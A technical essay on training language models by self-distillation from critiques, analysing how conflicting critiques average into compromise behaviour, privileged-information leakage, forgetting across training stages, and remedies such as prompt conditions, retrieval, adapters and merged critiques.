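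A policy that matches the mixture chooses a length without information about which reader it has, so it is wrong about as often as it is right. A policy that matches the geometric mean writes a paragraph more than half the time, although each teacher does so less than one time in five. If readers value the length they asked for at 1, the opposite at 0 and the paragraph at u, the geometric mean is better on average when u is above 0.5. A compromise isn't always worth that much, as with the function that returns numbers up to n, where no useful program lies between including n and leaving it out.

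Robert and Qader describe the two orders differently. They say putting the teacher first makes the student cover all of the teacher's modes, while putting the student first makes it settle on one. That description applies when there is a single teacher and the student is too limited to copy it. With several teachers and a flexible student, putting the student first favours answers that are reasonably likely under every teacher, even if they are not the most likely answers under any of them.

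Averaging token by token can also produce answers that no reader wants. Suppose two towns are 90 km, or 56 miles, apart, and half of the readers want each unit. Fine-tuning on whole revised answers would teach the policy to write "90 km" half the time and "56 miles" half the time. In on-policy self-distillation, two teachers, one told to use kilometers and the other miles, score the policy's own text. After "90", the miles teacher might give "miles" a probability of 0.6, and the other teacher might give it 0.01. The average is about 0.31, so the policy would often write "90 miles", which is the wrong distance. Using the geometric mean instead lowers that probability only to 0.11.

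### When the critique depends on the answer

A critic usually writes "too long" only about a long answer. At each position in an answer, a teacher's weight is then the chance that an answer beginning this way will receive critique c:

$$w_c(y_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_{y_{\ge t}\sim\pi}\big[p(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

The same averages describe the target of a single update, with these weights in place of p(c | x), but the weights now change with the policy. When the policy stops making a mistake, critiques of that mistake also stop and no longer compete with the others. A critique about division by zero therefore has little effect on programs that never divide.

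Because a comment depends on the response it criticises, one consistent critic can look like two who disagree. A reader who likes paragraphs will call a one-page response too long and a one-sentence response too short, and both comments move the policy towards the paragraph she wants. Two readers, one who prefers a single sentence and one who prefers a full page, could write the same comments, and the policy would again move towards a paragraph, which neither of them wants. The developer can tell the cases apart only by recording who wrote each comment.

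With some teachers, averaging cancels the critiques completely. The ideal feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues is a posterior, so multiplying it by the probability of each comment and adding up the results gives

$$\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,c)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\sum_c p(c\mid x,y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

A student that matched this average without seeing the comments would learn nothing and end up the same as the reference model. This is because the teacher writes the kind of answer a comment describes, even if the comment describes a bad one. SDPO's self-teacher can avoid this because it uses a critique to write a better answer. Luo and colleagues avoid it by leaving a favourable comment in the prompt.

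### What the prompt lets the policy predict

The leftover error can't exceed the entropy of the critique given the prompt, H(c | x). A rule that always applies has zero entropy, so a policy can absorb it without this error. It can also absorb a rule such as "Give the unit" if the prompt shows when a unit belongs in the answer. It can absorb one person's wish to leave out n, or a fact about one customer's order, only if the prompt points to that person or order.

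Even a partial clue to what the reader wants reduces the leftover error, and a stronger clue reduces it more. Suppose the wording of a question about mortgages makes it 90 percent certain that the reader wants one sentence. The mixture for that wording is (0.72, 0.09, 0.19), and the leftover error falls from 0.51 to 0.23 nats.

In *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in experiments. Self-distillation worked when the privileged information was a rule shared by all examples. It could build a fixed system prompt into the model with no loss of accuracy, and on two style benchmarks, CharacterBench and EmotionBench, it learned faster than GRPO and the older reinforcement-learning method PPO. It failed on mathematics, where the privileged information was specific to each problem. They explain that the student moves towards the geometric mean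 of the informed teachers, a consensus weaker than any one of them.

In their audit, Qiu and Agarwal cite this result and describe the student as learning "a privileged-information-free average of teachers". The divergence determines which average the student learns. The OPSD loss they used puts the teacher first in the divergence, so its ideal student would match the arithmetic mixture, as in Yang and colleagues' theorem.

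For each mathematics problem, the student averages over the range of solutions that seem possible from the problem alone. The answers to different problems don't contradict each other, because the prompts differ and a policy could in principle give each its own answer. Information about one problem can therefore still teach something general if the problems share a method. In Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments, for example, SDPO improved performance on new chemistry questions.

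None of these experiments varied critiques for the same prompt. We can still use Zhu and colleagues' distinction to test a critique by asking whether someone who saw only the prompt could have written it.

### Why the leftover error can do harm

An error that the policy can't reduce doesn't change the average gradient, but it does affect individual updates, because each one uses particular critiques. When the policy has reached the mixture in the mortgage example, the teacher-first gradient for the score of the one-sentence answer is 0.405 − 0.80 = −0.395 with the brief teacher and 0.405 − 0.01 = 0.395 with the thorough one. These gradients cancel on average, but each update still moves the policy away from the optimum. Averaging several critiques of the same prompt in one update would reduce this movement.

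If each training prompt has only one critique, the policy can also lower the loss by memorizing which critique goes with which prompt. The training loss can then fall below the theoretical limit, but the limit still applies to new prompts. Yang and colleagues argue that this memorization is how privileged information leaks into the weights.

The evidence comes from OPSD with worked solutions, using Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text. One trained model wrote that "the reference solution says" the answer was "No", although its prompt contained no reference solution. References to such missing solutions became more frequent over 100 training steps, while validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly and then levelled off, whereas it fell steadily with a separate, larger teacher that saw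 only what the student saw.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the student on less of the teacher's distribution. Training only on the teacher's most probable token caused the most leakage. Restricting the loss to the student's most probable token caused the least, but didn't stop it. A model trained on critiques could leak them in the same way, for example by mentioning a previous attempt that the user never saw.

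Their remedy, RLSD, lets a reward decide whether an answer becomes more or less probable, and uses the self-teacher only to divide the credit among its tokens. If A is the answer's advantage under GRPO, each token gets

$$\hat A_t=A\Big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\big(q_t/\pi_t\big)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)},\,0.8,\,1.2\Big)\Big]$$

where π_t and q_t are the probabilities of that token without and with the privileged information. Suppose "Don't include n" lowers the probability of ` + 1` from 0.6 to 0.1. With λ at 0.5, its starting value, the token gets an advantage of −1.1 if A is −1 and 0.9 if A is 1. The critique changes the size of the update but can't reverse its direction.

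RLSD averaged 56.2 percent on five tests of reasoning about images, compared with 53.9 for GRPO, 52.7 for SDPO and 52.5 for OPSD. RLSD's only privileged information was the final answer, and λ fell to zero over the first 50 steps, after which the method was ordinary GRPO. A gain of 2.3 points over GRPO is large for such a small and brief change, so it needs confirmation from repeated runs.

*Le Critique* (2026) separates the two roles more strictly by giving privileged information only to a value model, which estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This can make the policy's updates less noisy without changing which policy is best. However, the information must not depend on the rest of the answer, which rules out critiques of finished answers. Both methods need a trustworthy reward, so neither can resolve disagreements about taste.

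### Disagreement and rare critiques

Averaging helps when critics disagree because some of them are wrong. If three critics each misjudge an answer 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10 percent of the time. But averaging does harm when the critics disagree because they want different things and each is right about their own preference, and neither training loss distinguishes this case from the first.

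A minority's preference can almost disappear. Suppose only one reader in ten wants the full page about mortgages. The mixture gives the page a probability of 0.09, close to the minority's share, but the geometric mean gives it only 0.02. If the finished model always writes its most probable answer, it never writes the page with either loss. Training on an average reward has the same result, because the one-sentence answer satisfies nine readers in ten.

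Putting the student first gives a rare but emphatic objection more influence. Suppose the minority critics call a one-sentence answer unacceptable, and their teacher gives it a probability of one in a million instead of 0.01. The answer's probability then falls from 0.72 to 0.50 under the geometric mean but hardly changes under the arithmetic mixture. This extra influence may be desirable if the objection concerns safety, but one unreasonable critic would have it too.

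Preference learning has a closely related problem. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who made each comparison. They proved that ordinary preference learning combines these choices using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an answer by how often it beats the others on average.

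The rule can rank an option first even when most readers prefer another. Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer the sentence, then the paragraph, then the page, and 40 percent prefer the paragraph, then the page, then the sentence. The sentence beats each alternative 60 percent of the time. The paragraph beats the sentence 40 percent of the time and the page every time, for an average of 70 percent. A reward model trained on these choices would therefore rank the paragraph first.

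Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, because a wide range can reveal hidden disagreement. Critiques have an advantage over scores because they often include the reason for a preference. A developer who reads "Too short for someone buying their first home" can see what context was missing. Self-distillation loses this information if it averages the teachers without checking whether their critiques conflict.

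### Later critiques overwrite earlier ones

These averages assume that the policy trains on all the critiques together. In practice they arrive over time, and a loss on new critiques contains nothing that preserves the effect of old ones. As a simplified model, suppose each update moves the policy a fraction η of the way towards the current teacher:

$$\pi\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\pi+\eta\,q_c$$

Each later update reduces an old critique's influence by a fraction η, so after n updates a share (1 − η)ⁿ remains. With η at 0.05, about 8 percent remains after 50 updates. This fading is useful if the same user has changed their mind, but not if the later critiques came from other people.

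Real updates can also affect prompts unrelated to the new critiques, because all prompts share the same weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, measured such forgetting by training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. They used SDPO and GRPO and tested the model after every stage. Each stage covered a large subject rather than a single critique, and SDPO's self-teacher usually receives correct answers, with error messages added only for programming.

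With a self-teacher that never changed, SDPO learned more than GRPO at first. It reached 56.4 percent in mathematics after the first stage, compared with GRPO's 44.7, and 65.7 percent in science after the second, compared with GRPO's 56.4. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 percent, barely above the untrained model's 32.7, and its tool use score had fallen to 9.9 percent from the 48.9 it started with. A version of SDPO whose self-teacher moved 5 percent of the way towards the policy at each step collapsed after the third stage. GRPO ended above the untrained model in every category.

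When Wang and colleagues trained on one subject at a time, scores mostly improved on tasks that were very similar to the training data or very different from it, and the largest drops came on tasks in between. After SDPO training on any one of the four subjects, scores on GPQA, the test of harder science questions, fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points with the fixed self-teacher and by 4.6 to 7.1 points with the one that moved 5 percent of the way at each step. After GRPO, they fell by at most 0.7 points. If training on critiques has the same effect, the prompts most at risk are those that resemble the criticized one but need a different answer, like C3PO's near-scope prompts.

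Their results for single subjects were otherwise more favourable than those of Adhinarta and colleagues. For instance, training on science with a fixed self-teacher raised the model's AIME score from 32.7 to 55.6 percent. So SDPO doesn't damage every other skill, but repeatedly changing the subject was clearly harmful.

Wang and colleagues also tested a more stable way to update the self-teacher. They moved its weights towards the policy's every ten steps and froze them in between. In mathematics training, this method averaged 71.8 percent on five tests, compared with 65.3 percent for updates at every step with the same overall speed. Those runs covered only mathematics, so they don't measure whether the change prevents forgetting across subjects.

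Retraining on old and new critiques together is a simpler protection. In the ILF summarization study, a model trained from scratch on revisions from all three rounds did better than one fine-tuned round by round. This takes more compute with every round, and old critiques gradually go out of date.

### Withdrawing a critique

A user may retract a critique, or a developer may discover that it was wrong. If the critique is still text in a prompt, deleting it is enough. Once the policy has absorbed it, no single part of the weights contains it. Its effects also spread beyond the original update, because that update changes the later answers that critics comment on.

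Training on the opposite critique doesn't restore the earlier behaviour. Suppose the policy wrote a paragraph 60 percent of the time before a developer mistakenly trained it on "be brief". Adding an equal number of "be thorough" critiques would move the policy towards the mixture, which writes a paragraph only 19 percent of the time. To undo an update, the developer needs a record of how the policy behaved beforehand.

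The reliable way to remove a critique's effect is to return to the weights saved before it and repeat all later training without it. This requires saved weights and a dated log of critiques, and on-policy methods also need a new round of answers and comments. Adding an instruction such as "Include n after all" to the prompt takes much less work, but it works against the trained habit, and someone has to add it every time.

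### Remedies and what they cost

The remaining options avoid putting all the critiques into one set of weights, or resolve conflicts before training starts.

| Remedy | Main cost | How to withdraw a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Keep conditions in the prompt | A longer prompt for every request | Delete the condition |
| Retrieve stored critiques when relevant | A search before each answer | Delete the stored critique |
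| Train separate adapters | More weights to train, store and choose between | Delete the adapter, or retrain it without the critique |
| Merge critiques before training | A model call and some human review | Retrain the policy without it |

Keeping conditions in the prompt is the most direct way to supply the missing information. If the prompt specifies that this reader wants one sentence, the policy no longer has to average over readers. Luo and colleagues point out that the ideal feedback-conditional policy for a given comment doesn't depend on how often that comment occurs in training, as long as it occurs at all. The policy can therefore keep a separate behaviour for a rare preference, although in practice it will learn that behaviour less accurately from few examples. Luo and colleagues' experiments show that a policy can follow such conditions, but they didn't include conflicting groups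 of users.

Conditions become less reliable as more are added. In the shop experiment by Asawa and colleagues, a teacher that saw all 30 discount rules trained a less accurate student than one that saw only the rules it needed. Prompts work best for a few preferences that belong to a known user or task.

Retrieval keeps the prompt short by searching a store of critiques and adding only the relevant ones. The shop experiment supports selecting rules, but there a model checked every rule during training. Searching at test time is harder because most critiques are irrelevant to most prompts. Suppose a critique applies to 1 percent of prompts, and the search finds it for 90 percent of those but also adds it to 5 percent of the others. The critique would then be irrelevant to about 85 percent of the prompts it was added to. Storing general lessons may work better than storing raw exchanges, as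 it did when Qwen3-8B reused its own mathematics solutions.

Adapters are small sets of additional weights that a developer can attach to an unchanged model. LoRA, the usual kind, leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

Training a separate low-rank adapter for each group of readers would prevent one group's critiques from overwriting another's. At the rank of 64 that Qiu and Agarwal used, an adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns adds about 524,000 numbers, or 3 percent of the matrix's original 16.8 million. But the developer has to know which group a user belongs to, and a group with few critiques provides little data for training its adapter.

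Separate adapters also don't improve the training signal. Qiu and Agarwal found that OPSD with worked solutions eventually lowered accuracy below its starting level, whether they trained a LoRA adapter or all the model's weights. Adapters are most promising for a large, stable group with its own conventions, such as the programmers at one company, but the OPSD experiments provide no evidence that adapters keep conflicting critiques separate.

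Merging critiques changes the training data instead of the model. A person or a model reads all the critiques of a prompt and writes a single critique that the self-teacher can follow. MulFeRL does this with comments on failed answers to the same mathematics problem, where the critics share a goal and a grader can check the result. Li and colleagues didn't measure the effect of merging separately, and their experiment involved no differences of taste.

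For the mortgage question, merging "too long" and "too short" into "write a medium-length answer" would produce the same compromise as the geometric mean. A better merger would be based on the reason behind each comment. If the readers who wanted a full page were all about to buy a home, the rule could be "Give one sentence, unless the user is planning to borrow." The policy could learn to apply that rule when the prompt mentions a planned purchase, and to ask about the user's plans when it doesn't.
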